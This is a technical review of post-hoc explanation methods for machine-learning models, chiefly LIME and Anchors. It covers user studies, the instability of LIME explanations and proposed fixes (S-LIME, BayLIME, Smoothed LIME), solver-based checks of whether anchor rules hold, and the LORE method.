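The 2018 and 2020 studies seem to conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In 2018, students could skip questions, and those with anchors were usually right when they chose to answer. The freedom to skip probably explains much of the contrast between the studies. If students had guessed at random instead of skipping, the 2018 scores on the income data would have been roughly 72% with anchors and 66% with LIME after one explanation, and 73% with anchors and 81% with LIME after two. The scores after two explanations are close to the 2020 results on the same dataset, 76% with Anchors and 82% with LIME, though the 2020 figures also include counterfactual questions.

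Memory may matter too. Students in 2018 saw one or two explanations at a time, while those in the 2020 forward test saw 16 and then had to make predictions without them. Some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found that relying on memory lowers accuracy more for people who learn rules than for people who learn weights. Participants predicted a model's classification of mushrooms with 78.7% accuracy when they could see the rules, but 63.9% when they had to remember them. Those who had learned weights did about equally well either way.

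Balancing could also have hurt Anchors. The model's mistakes are probably closer to its decision boundary than its correct predictions, and anchors tend to be narrowest there. Hase and Bansal chose not to use submodular pick, because two of their methods have no notion of coverage. They acknowledged that LIME and Anchors might do better on forward tests with selected examples.

The participants were broadly similar, since both studies used students with some technical training. Neither shows how well a loan applicant would do. The age of the models is a bigger concern for text than for tables. The 2020 text model was a recurrent network for single sentences, and results for it may not carry over to today's language models. Small networks for tabular data are still in use, including in *Rules or Weights?*

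### Later tests with people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of rules and weights, with 340 people recruited online. They explained each model as a whole, using either a decision tree or a logistic regression, so the study does not test Anchors or LIME directly. On mushrooms, people who could see the explanations scored 78.7% with rules and 65.6% with weights. On wine quality, people working from memory scored higher with weights, at 72.3% compared with 63.9% for rules.

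Their counterfactual task was harder, because people had to change one value themselves to alter the model's output. On the wine data, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with rules, but on the mushroom data the difference was not significant. The researchers point out that the mushroom data are less linear, which suits rules, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. Their results, like those of the 2020 study, show that an explanation can help on one dataset and not on another.

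*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* supports the finding about ratings. In the study, 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify time series, using highlighted regions that resembled an attribution. The researchers controlled how much the highlighting overlapped with the region the AI used. Participants' accuracy was lower with 70% overlap than with full overlap, but did not fall further at 55%. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well above chance. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and users of LIME or Anchors can't normally check whether an explanation is correct.

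An earlier comparison of LIME and SHAP, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), also found no correlation between LIME users' confidence and their scores. LIME users with little expertise scored higher than more experienced ones.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors and two other tools with 818 non-experts. They showed participants the explanation for a loan applicant and asked whether the model would approve that applicant's loan. This measures how well people can read an explanation, but not whether they can predict the model's output on other inputs. For biased models, people who better understood the explanations trusted the model less, so a tool that raises trust may be one that people understand poorly.

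None of these studies repeats the 2020 comparison of LIME and Anchors, and some newer work omits its precautions. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had participants predict the model's output for the same texts that the explanations described. It also chose texts on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant who always gave the correct label would have matched the model at least 80% of the time.

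### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's two rounds with both people and language models to test explanations that a model writes about itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses two rounds, and compares attributions put into words with a model's written reasoning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that written reasoning was considerably more helpful for prediction in this line of work, but warns that a language model can predict without using the explanation.

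*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave SHAP values to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and asked them to predict whether a model's output for an altered input would be higher, lower or similar. The two LLMs were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% with an added written explanation, not a significant difference. With SHAP values alone, GPT-4o was right 46.7% of the time, the same score as always answering "higher", which was correct for 28 of the 60 inputs.

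## Why repeated runs of LIME disagree, and the repairs

Running LIME twice on the same input can produce two different explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *BayLIME* with a photograph that an image network labelled "Bernese mountain dog". They ran LIME three times, using 100 altered copies of the photograph each time, and marked the patches that counted most for or against the label. The marked patches differed noticeably between runs, although the network, photograph and settings were the same. More copies would have made the results more alike, but LIME's running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, and 100 copies already took about 20 seconds on their computer.

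The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists three sources of uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues identified in 2019: the random draw of copies, the sampling proximity, which LIME controls through the kernel width, and differences in how the model behaves around different inputs. Extra copies help only with the random draw. A different kernel width or a tiny change to the input can still change the explanation.

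### Fifty runs on one input

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, measured the effect of the random draw with the LEAF software framework. They ran an explainer 50 times on the same input and kept the K features with the largest weights from each run. They defined reiteration similarity as the average Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs. With K set to 4, two runs score 3/5, or 0.6, if they share three features, and 2/6, or 0.33, if they share two. The order of the K features and the size of their weights within that set do not affect the score.

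Their first example was a random forest that predicted from ten features, mainly personality traits, whether a person often consumes caffeine. They gave LIME and KernelSHAP 5,000 samples each. SHAP returned the same four features in all 50 runs, which is a reiteration similarity of 1, while LIME's four features varied. SHAP's shortened explanation also came closer to the model's output for that person, scoring 0.949 against LIME's 0.78. But SHAP matched the model less well on altered copies of that person's data, with a local fidelity of 0.375 against LIME's 0.762. Amparore and colleagues note that this last measure favours LIME.

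SHAP was perfectly stable here because the dataset had only ten features, which have 1,024 possible subsets. By default, the SHAP software evaluates up to 2F + 2,048 subsets for F features, so it can evaluate all 1,024 without random sampling. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, of which the default covers 2,078. SHAP's explanations also varied between runs on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

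The tests covered 100 inputs from each dataset and six kinds of model. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest to explain consistently. On the caffeine data, LIME was highly stable only for linear and logistic models, and only with longer lists of features. On the heart-risk data, stability tended to fall as neural networks became more non-linear, though some simple networks also had unstable explanations. Stability differed little between inputs the network classified correctly and those it got wrong.

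Longer lists raise the reiteration similarity even if the explainer is no better. An explainer that picked four of the ten caffeine features at random would score 0.27 on average. If it picked eight of the ten, the average would be 0.67, because two lists of eight must share at least six features. If it picked four out of 279, the average would be below 0.01. A similarity of 0.6 would therefore be poor for eight features out of ten but good for four out of 279.

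### What LIME approaches with enough copies

Drawing more copies helps only if the explanations converge as the number of copies grows. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that they do for tabular data, using a version of LIME close to the default. The main difference is that their version omits a penalty on the weights, which has little effect at the default settings.

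The tabular version divides each numerical column into bands, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make an altered copy, it picks a band at random for every column and then draws a value from within that band. The surrogate receives only a one or a zero for each column, depending on whether the copy is in the same band as the input. As the number of copies grows, the surrogate's coefficients approach fixed values that can be written as a formula. When the kernel is very wide, the formula for column j simplifies to

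β_j = E[f(z), given that z_j is in the input's band] − E[f(z), given that z_j is in another band]

with both averages taken over the altered copies. For example, an income coefficient of 0.2 would mean that the model's average output is 0.2 higher for copies in the applicant's income band than for the rest. It would not show how the output changes if this applicant earns slightly more.

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient is the model's own coefficient multiplied by the difference between the mean of the input's band and the average of the other bands' means. Columns the model does not use get a coefficient of zero. This is reassuring, because an explainer that failed on linear models would be hard to trust on neural networks. But the multiplier can differ between columns, so LIME may rank them differently from the model. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Explaining the Explainer*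 (2020), tested a simplified version of LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other columns that the model did not use. LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although both influence the output equally strongly.

The multiplier can also be zero. Suppose a bank's model adds one point to an applicant's score for every 1,000 of income, and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. The table shows the income coefficient that LIME approaches.

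| Applicant's income | Four bands | Five bands |
|---|---|---|
| 49,000 | −16.7 | 0 |
| 51,000 | +16.7 | 0 |
| 74,000 | +16.7 | +25 |

With five bands, an applicant who earns 51,000 is in the band from 40,000 to 60,000, whose mean is 50,000. The means of the other four bands, 10,000, 30,000, 70,000 and 90,000, also average 50,000. The difference is zero, so LIME assigns income no importance, even if it is the only feature the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features. For an input in the middle of the data, going from four bands to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

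The first two rows of the table show how a small change in the input can reverse an explanation. The applicants' incomes differ by 2,000 and their scores by two points, but one coefficient is negative and the other positive. Both are calculated correctly, since an income of 49,000 is in a below-average band and 51,000 is in an above-average one. Still, a reader who compared the explanations would think the model treats the applicants very differently. The applicants on 51,000 and 74,000, however, get the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, in general, the limit depends only on which bands the input is in. They suggest that jumps at the borders may explain some of the instability other researchers had observed between similar inputs. More copies cannot remove these jumps, because the limit itself changes at the border.

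For images, the limit is easier to relate to the model. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Integrated gradients is an explainer that averages the model's gradient along a path from a reference image to the input.

### How many copies are enough

*GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is sufficient for LIME's coefficients to be within a distance ε of their limit. It applies when LIME keeps or removes each of d parts with equal probability, and it grows in proportion to

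d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²) / ε²

where σ is the kernel width. For ten parts, the factor 2^(4d) alone is about 1.1 trillion. This is an upper bound, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice. But it suggests which cases are difficult. Each extra part multiplies the factor 2^(4d) by 16, and narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the last exponential by about 163,000.

Narrow kernels need so many copies because LIME weights the copies only after drawing them. If it removes each of ten parts with probability one half, only about 1% of the copies keep nine or more parts. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to that 1%, so a run with 1,000 copies effectively relies on about ten.

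### The kernel width

Published accounts disagree on LIME's default width for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg gave it as 0.75d in their first paper and √(0.75d) in their second, where d is the number of columns, while *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gave it as 0.75. For 12 columns, these widths are 9, 3 and 0.75. A paper that uses "LIME with default settings" as a baseline should therefore state the width used.

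If the default width is √(0.75d), the kernel is hardly local. A copy that differs from the input in m columns gets weight exp(−m/(2σ²)), which is then exp(−m/(1.5d)). Even a copy that differs in every column gets a weight of 0.51, about half that of a copy in all the same bands as the input. Garreau and von Luxburg note that a large default width has nearly the same effect as weighting every copy equally.

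A narrower kernel can remove an important feature from the explanation. With the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ but left x₁ with a non-zero coefficient. That experiment used the straight-line distance between the actual values. The second paper used the default weights, which depend only on the bands, and found that the width then has no effect on the explanation of a linear model. The width still affected the explanation of a non-linear model of wine data, where the coefficient for colour intensity was about zero at a width near 1. The researchers warn that a coefficient can be negative at some widths and positive at others, so two careful users could reach opposite conclusions about the same feature.

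As the width approaches zero, so do all the coefficients. When Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data, every feature had a weight of zero at a width of 0.1, and the order of the features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. In the two cases they plotted, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

This is consistent with the idea behind LIME, that a model becomes simpler the closer one looks, because reducing the width does not move LIME's altered copies closer to the input. In the usual representation, a part is either present or absent, so even the nearest altered copy lacks a whole patch or word. If one missing part counts as a distance of 1, that copy's weight at a width of 0.1 is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Practically all the weight is then on the original input, and the surrogate can match that single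 point with a constant.

### Removing the randomness, or drawing more copies

DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME, fits the surrogate to real training cases instead of random copies. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering and uses the cases in the cluster nearest to the input. Repeated runs are therefore identical. But Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, object that the method needs the training data and that an input may have few real cases near it. An applicant with an unusual combination of income and debt would get the same explanation on every run, based on people who are not much like them.

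Stabilized-LIME (S-LIME), by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the random copies and uses a statistical test to decide how many to draw. Gaudel and colleagues used the same abbreviation for Smoothed LIME, which addresses the kernel width instead.

LIME's selection step adds features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet explain. When two candidates are almost tied, the winner depends on which copies LIME happened to draw. Stabilized LIME works as follows:

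1. Find the two leading candidates and the difference between their correlations.
2. Estimate p, the probability that a fresh set of n copies would reverse their order.
3. If p is no higher than a chosen limit α, accept the leader and go on to the next feature.
4. Otherwise, increase the number of copies to n · (Z_α / Z_p)² and start again.

Here Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If α is 0.05 and 1,000 copies give a p of 0.2, the method needs about 3,800 copies; if they give a p of 0.3, it needs about 9,800. The method also caps the number of copies, because two features that matter equally would never pass the test.

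In the first experiment, the researchers used LIME to explain a random forest's prediction for one case in a breast tumour dataset with 30 features. Over 100 runs with 1,000 copies each, only three features were consistently in the top five. The researchers also explained a neural network's predictions of sepsis for two intensive care patients. Each patient had 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which gave LIME 600 features to choose from. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity over 20 runs for the top feature alone and for longer lists.

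| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, stabilized | Patient 1, LIME | Patient 1, stabilized | Patient 2, LIME | Patient 2, stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

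For the tumour, LIME always ranked the same two features at the top, but their order varied. A similarity of 0.61 results if one feature comes first in 15 runs and the other in five. For the sepsis patients, LIME's lists had little in common, but with 600 features, even a similarity of 0.2 is far above what random lists would score, so LIME's choice of features was not purely random.

The comparison gave LIME 1,000 copies but let Stabilized LIME draw up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patients. Plain LIME with 100,000 copies might have been just as stable. The experiment shows that enough copies make LIME's selection consistent and that the test can find a suitable number automatically, but not that the test makes better use of a given number of queries.

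In another experiment, the researchers used a known formula as the black box, which would have let them check whether the stable order was correct. Stabilized LIME had a similarity of 1 between runs for every list length, compared with 0.82 for LIME's top two features and 0.79 for its top four. The paper gives the expected order as x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, but differentiating its formula at the test point gives slopes of 11.3 for x₂ and 10.9 for x₁, which makes x₂ slightly more influential. A method could score 1 with either order, because the score only measures agreement between runs. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features, even a stable one, may not suit a model like the sepsis network.

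*GLIME* instead draws the copies near the input, so fewer are wasted on regions where the kernel weight is almost zero.

### Adding prior knowledge

Bayesian regression starts with an estimate of each coefficient, called the prior, and updates it with data. Unlike plain LIME, it also gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. According to Zhao and colleagues, BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, uses the width of these ranges to determine how many copies to draw. Its purpose is similar to that of Stabilized LIME, but it also shows users how uncertain each coefficient still is.

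BayLIME uses the prior itself to make explanations more consistent. In the simplest case, with one feature and equally weighted copies, its coefficient is

β = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · β_prior + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · β_LIME

where n is the number of copies, w is their kernel weight, λ is the confidence in the prior and α is the precision of the new data. Zhao and colleagues tried ratios λ/α of 20 and 200. With 100 copies and w equal to 1, the prior makes up 17% of the result at the lower ratio and 67% at the higher one. The random draw affects only β_LIME, so a larger share for the prior means less variation between runs.

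Kendall's W measures the consistency of repeated rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Over 200 explanations of a house-price prediction, LIME's W was very low with fewer than 200 copies. BayLIME was more consistent when it had a prior based on explanations of similar houses. Without such a prior, it was indistinguishable from LIME, so the gain came from the added information and not from Bayesian regression itself.

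The prior also made explanations less sensitive to the kernel width in a test with 5,000 random pairs of widths. This too follows from the formula, since the prior does not depend on the kernel.

Both results are partly due to the test's design, because the prior stayed the same in every run. If BayLIME never queried the black box, it would return that prior every time and be perfectly consistent. In some settings, consistency fell at first as the number of copies rose, because the explanations moved away from the fixed prior before there were enough new data to make them agree.

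To test whether the explanations were also more accurate, Zhao and colleagues used traffic-sign networks with a backdoor, trained to give a wrong answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. A good explanation should highlight that pattern, so the score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the pattern, divided by the total area they cover. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to locate such patterns. The figures are averages over 500 images.

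| Method | BadNet backdoor | TrojanAttack backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |

BayLIME had the highest score for both, but its lead over LIME was small. Surprisingly, the prior helped with BadNet even though NeuralCleanse's guess never overlapped the pattern. In the paper's example, the guess was very close to the pattern, which may be why it was still useful.

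BayLIME can also take its prior from GradCAM, an explainer that uses a network's gradients. With roughly 100 to 400 copies, the combination did better than LIME, SHAP or GradCAM alone on tests that delete or insert the most important parts of an image. But GradCAM needs access to the network's internals, so this version of BayLIME cannot explain a black-box model, such as a supplier's model that a bank can only query.

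Zhao and colleagues concede that with a bad prior, BayLIME's explanations could be "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that all Bayesian methods depend on good priors, and that these should come from tools with a good record. This is sensible, but checking a tool's record requires a measure of accuracy, which a consistency test does not provide.

### Choosing a better neighbourhood

OptiLIME keeps LIME's sampling and adjusts the kernel width. Its developers found that wider kernels give more stable explanations, so it searches for the width that best balances stability against the surrogate's fit to the black box. Gaudel and colleagues report that the developers stressed that the width must be chosen separately for each input. Two applicants could then get explanations that cover neighbourhoods of different sizes. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method does not make explanations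 more stable at a given width.

Smoothed LIME, by Gaudel and colleagues, changes the copies themselves by letting a part be partly present, so a copy can be as close to the input as the width requires. In a photograph, a patch with a value of 0.9 blends 90% of the original with 10% black. At a width of 0.1, the method draws every patch's value between 0.9 and 1 and gives all copies equal weight. For tables, it adds random noise whose standard deviation is the width. As the width approaches zero, the explanation's weights approach the model's gradient at the input instead of shrinking to zero.

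The next table compares the methods on tabular datasets about diabetes and re-arrest. Each method uses the width that gave it the best average R².

| Data and black box | R², LIME | R², smoothed | Recall, LIME | Recall, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
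| Re-arrest, decision tree | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Smoothed LIME was much better than LIME for logistic regression on the re-arrest data and about the same for decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very narrow neighbourhood usually contains no change in output. For image networks, the average R² rose from 0.55 to 0.84 with AlexNet on small colour photographs, but was almost unchanged with VGG16 on handwritten digits (0.57 for LIME and 0.56 for Smoothed LIME).

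Recall is more convincing than R² here, because high recall shows that Smoothed LIME found the right features. Any smooth function is nearly linear at a small enough scale, so if each method's R² comes from its own copies, Smoothed LIME can get a high value just by staying close to the input. The method cannot be used for text, because a word cannot be partly present. It repairs the narrow kernel, but its effect on stability was left to future work, so it has not been shown to make repeated runs agree.

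LINEX addresses explanations that change between similar inputs. It uses several sets of altered copies of the input, called environments, and looks for an explanation that holds across all of them. This should favour features whose effect is the same throughout the neighbourhood. But a feature whose effect really does reverse nearby may get little weight, even when the user needs to know about the reversal.

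### Stable and wrong

An explainer that gives every applicant the same reasons is perfectly stable, so on stability alone it would rank at least as high as LIME and every method meant to repair LIME. A ranking of explainers therefore needs a separate measure of whether the explanations are correct.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs of LIME name different top features, at least one of them differs from the result LIME would give with unlimited copies, and someone who sees only one run cannot know whether that run does. If the runs agree, they may all contain the same error. For example, with five bands, every sufficiently long run would assign income no effect on the score of the applicant who earns 51,000.

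## Checking whether an anchor's rule really holds

An anchor's rule has an exception if an input satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction from the one being explained. Anchors looks for exceptions only by sampling from its perturbation distribution, and it tolerates them in up to 5% of the inputs that satisfy the rule. For some kinds of model, a program called a solver can search every possible input instead. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. On four of their five datasets, more than 80% of the anchors had exceptions.

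Their introductory example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" to explain why the model labelled a pit viper a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The rule also includes two features, hair and teeth, that the model doesn't use.

### Searching for a counterexample

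In a boosted-tree model, each tree adds a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The animal model has one tree per class, and each tree tests one condition. The mammal tree, for example, gives a score of 0.3615 if the animal produces milk and −0.0537 if it doesn't.

Ignatiev and colleagues write every path through every tree as a constraint of the form "if these answers, then this score", and add constraints that sum the scores for each class. They pass the constraints to Z3, a solver that either finds values that meet all of them or proves that there are none. To check a rule, they ask Z3 for an input that satisfies the rule but gives some other class a score at least as high as that of the class the rule predicts. The rule holds everywhere if no such input exists; otherwise, Z3 returns one as a counterexample.

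The same query can also produce a correct rule from scratch:

1. Start with all the feature values of the input, which together fix the prediction.
2. Leave out one value and ask the solver for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, drop the value for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat this for each remaining value.

For a bear, which the model labels a mammal, the only condition left is "produces milk", because no other class can score as high as 0.3615. For the pit viper, six conditions remain: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

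The result is an abductive explanation, a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the same prediction for every possible input sharing them, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Removing values in a different order can produce a different explanation, possibly of a different length. Finding the smallest one is much harder and can take an exponential number of steps. The same three researchers had introduced the approach in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019). It works for any model that can be written as constraints a solver can handle, so it needs access to the model itself.

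### A model with three features

Suppose a bank's model looks at income, debt and past bankruptcy. It approves applicants with a high income unless they have both high debt and a past bankruptcy, and it refuses everyone else. One applicant has a high income, low debt and no past bankruptcy, so the model approves the loan. Among the copies of this applicant that Anchors draws, 50% have a high income, 20% have high debt and 10% have a past bankruptcy, all independently.

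| Rule | Precision on the drawn copies | Coverage | Precision if all combinations count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 98% | 50% | 75% |
| Low debt, no bankruptcy | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| High income, low debt | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| High income, no bankruptcy | 100% | 45% | 100% |

The anchor is "high income". Only 2% of the copies with a high income have both high debt and a bankruptcy (0.2 × 0.1), which is within the 5% allowance. But those copies are exceptions to the rule, so the anchor is not an abductive explanation. The applicant has two abductive explanations, "high income, low debt" and "high income, no bankruptcy", and a method that returns only one does not reveal the other.

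### Five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues used the three tabular datasets from the Anchors study, on income, loans and re-arrest, and added German credit records and COMPAS, a dataset on the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. For each dataset, they trained a model with 50 trees per class and explained every distinct input, from 778 for COMPAS to 5,579 for income.

LIME doesn't return rules, so its top features were fixed at the input's values to form one. The number of features was set to the length of an abductive explanation for the same input. The solver then sorted the rules into three groups. A rule is incorrect if it has at least one exception, and redundant if it is correct and would still hold without one of its conditions. The remaining rules are correct and minimal. All figures are percentages.

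| Data | Incorrect, Anchors | Incorrect, LIME | Redundant, Anchors | Redundant, LIME | Correct and minimal, Anchors | Correct and minimal, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5 | 61.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |
| Loans | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 97.0 | 75.6 |
| Re-arrest | 99.4 | 94.1 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 84.4 | 71.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| German credit | 99.7 | 85.3 | 0.2 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

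A rule counts as incorrect here whether it fails for one input in a million or for half of them, so these figures do not show that Anchors violated its guarantee.

LIME had fewer incorrect rules than Anchors on four datasets, but the results don't show that it chooses better features. Its rules were longer, and a longer rule leaves less room for exceptions. On German credit, anchors averaged 2.2 conditions, while the abductive explanations that set the length of LIME's rules averaged 9.0. On loans, where the averages were 1.3 and 1.4, Anchors did far better than LIME.

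Every incorrect rule can be repaired, since a rule that specifies every feature value is always correct. To keep as much of the original rule as possible, the repair procedure tries dropping features outside the rule before those inside it. The pit viper's repaired rule keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops the conditions on hair and teeth, and adds four others. Correct rules averaged 4.2 conditions for income and 6.0 for re-arrest, compared with 2.8 and 3.3 for the anchors.

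Checking a rule took less than 0.2 seconds on average for four of the datasets. German credit took the longest, at 1.3 seconds for a check, 8.3 for a repair and 63 to find the smallest correct rule. The models were fairly small, and Ignatiev and colleagues expected the method to be limited to small and medium-sized ones.

### Counting the exceptions

*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, a companion study by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, measured how common the exceptions are. The researchers counted all the inputs that satisfy an anchor and calculated what share of them got the original prediction. Their black box was a binarized neural network, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, so they could write it as a logical formula. The formula for the income data had about 50,000 variables.

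On 300 test inputs from each of three datasets, Anchors estimated the precision of its rules at about 0.99 on average. The table shows the precision found by counting, first over all inputs that satisfy the rule and then over only those that also match the original input on at least half of the remaining features. Each value is 0.99 minus the average gap between the estimated and counted precision.

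| Data | Reported by Anchors | Counted, all inputs | Counted, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Re-arrest | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Exact counting was too slow, so they used an approximate counter. It guarantees only that each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. In earlier studies, though, the observed error was about 4%, which is too small to explain most of these gaps.

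Narodytska and colleagues concluded that Anchors' estimates can be unrealistically high. But Anchors estimates precision on copies that borrow their values from real people, while the count gives every combination the same weight. In the three-feature example, 98% and 75% are both correct for the rule "high income", depending on the weighting. The gaps therefore include the difference between the two distributions as well as any sampling error, and the study does not separate them. Weighting each input by how often Anchors would draw it would have shown whether the sampling was at fault. Still, the reported figure is badly misleading for someone who takes "precision 0.99" to mean 99% of all conceivable applicants.

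### Impossible inputs and tolerable exceptions

The usual objection to a strict guarantee is that it covers many inputs that can't exist. In the income data, a solver could refute a rule with a counterexample in which a husband has never been married. An abductive explanation must hold for such inputs too, so it can include conditions that make no difference for any real person. If lenders never gave large loans to people with a past bankruptcy, nobody would have both high debt and a bankruptcy. "High income" would then be enough for every real applicant, and a second condition would only make the rule longer and narrower.

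This reply doesn't apply to every exception, since the toad is a real animal in the dataset. But Ignatiev and colleagues don't report how many of the incorrect rules had a realistic counterexample, so we can't tell from the table above how often the rules would mislead a user.

One remedy is to tell the solver which inputs are possible. Narodytska and colleagues do this in a separate part of their formula, although they note that this part may be impossible to write for data such as images. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a second function, the context indicator, which outputs 1 for inputs that belong to the distribution of interest. A changed prediction counts against an explanation only if the indicator accepts the input. If the indicator wrongly rejects unusual but real applicants, the check would miss the exceptions that affect them.

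Another remedy is to allow some exceptions. A probabilistic abductive explanation, the subject of *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), is a set of feature values that preserves the prediction for at least a chosen share of inputs. Koriche and colleagues' two-condition loan rule, with 2% exceptions, is an example. Anchors allow exceptions too, but here a solver or counter can calculate their share from the model itself, which avoids the risk of an unlucky sample. Whether a rule meets the threshold still depends on the distribution of inputs. With a threshold of 95%, "high income" qualifies if the combinations occur as often as in Anchors' copies, but not if they are all equally likely.

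### Which words Anchors picks

For text, Lopardo and colleagues took a different approach and proved which words Anchors should choose when the model is known. They analysed an idealised version that examines every possible rule instead of searching step by step. Their models use TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by a weight for how rare it is:

v = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

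N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word found in 99 of them gets a weight of 3.3, and a word found in nine gets 5.6.

In a linear model, each word also has a coefficient λ. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, to a close approximation for long documents, Anchors ranks the words by λ · v and adds them from the top until the rule is precise enough. It leaves out words that count against the prediction. In the collection of 999 reviews, the rarer word would come first even if its coefficient were 0.6 and the more common word's were 1.0, because its λ · v would be 3.36, compared with 3.30. This ranking is a good result for Anchors, because λ · v is exactly what one occurrence of the word adds to the model's score.

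A neural network is roughly linear near any one document, so they replaced λ with the network's partial derivative for each word and tested whether the ranking still predicted the anchor. For a three-layer network, the average Jaccard similarity between the anchor and the predicted words was 0.68 on restaurant reviews, 0.50 on Yelp and 0.45 on film reviews. When they kept only reviews with a predicted probability below 0.75, the average similarity rose to 0.74, 0.82 and 0.68, much as it had for a linear model.

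They also proved that the idealised version never includes a word the model ignores. The official code can include such words, probably because an irrelevant word can seem to raise the precision by chance in a finite sample. Irrelevant conditions can also appear in rules for tabular data, as the conditions on hair and teeth in the pit viper's rule show.

### Rules from a local decision tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed another way to find a rule using only queries. Their method, LORE, fits a small decision tree around the input and takes the rule from the tree:

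1. Make many identical copies of the input. Over ten generations, swap values between copies, redraw some values at random, and keep the copies that are close to the input and have the desired output.
2. Do this once for the input's own output and once for the opposite output, to get 1,000 neighbours in total, about half of each kind.
3. Fit a decision tree to the neighbours, labelled with the black box's outputs.
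4. Return the conditions along the input's path through the tree as the rule.
5. Find the paths that lead to the opposite output and return those that need the fewest changes as counterfactual rules.

In the paper's example, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule for the refusal is "aged 25 or under, a clerk, and an income of at most 900". The two counterfactual rules keep the applicant's age and require either an income above 900 or a different job. The tree also has paths to approval for people over 25, but LORE leaves them out because these paths require two changes. An anchor does not include counterfactual rules.

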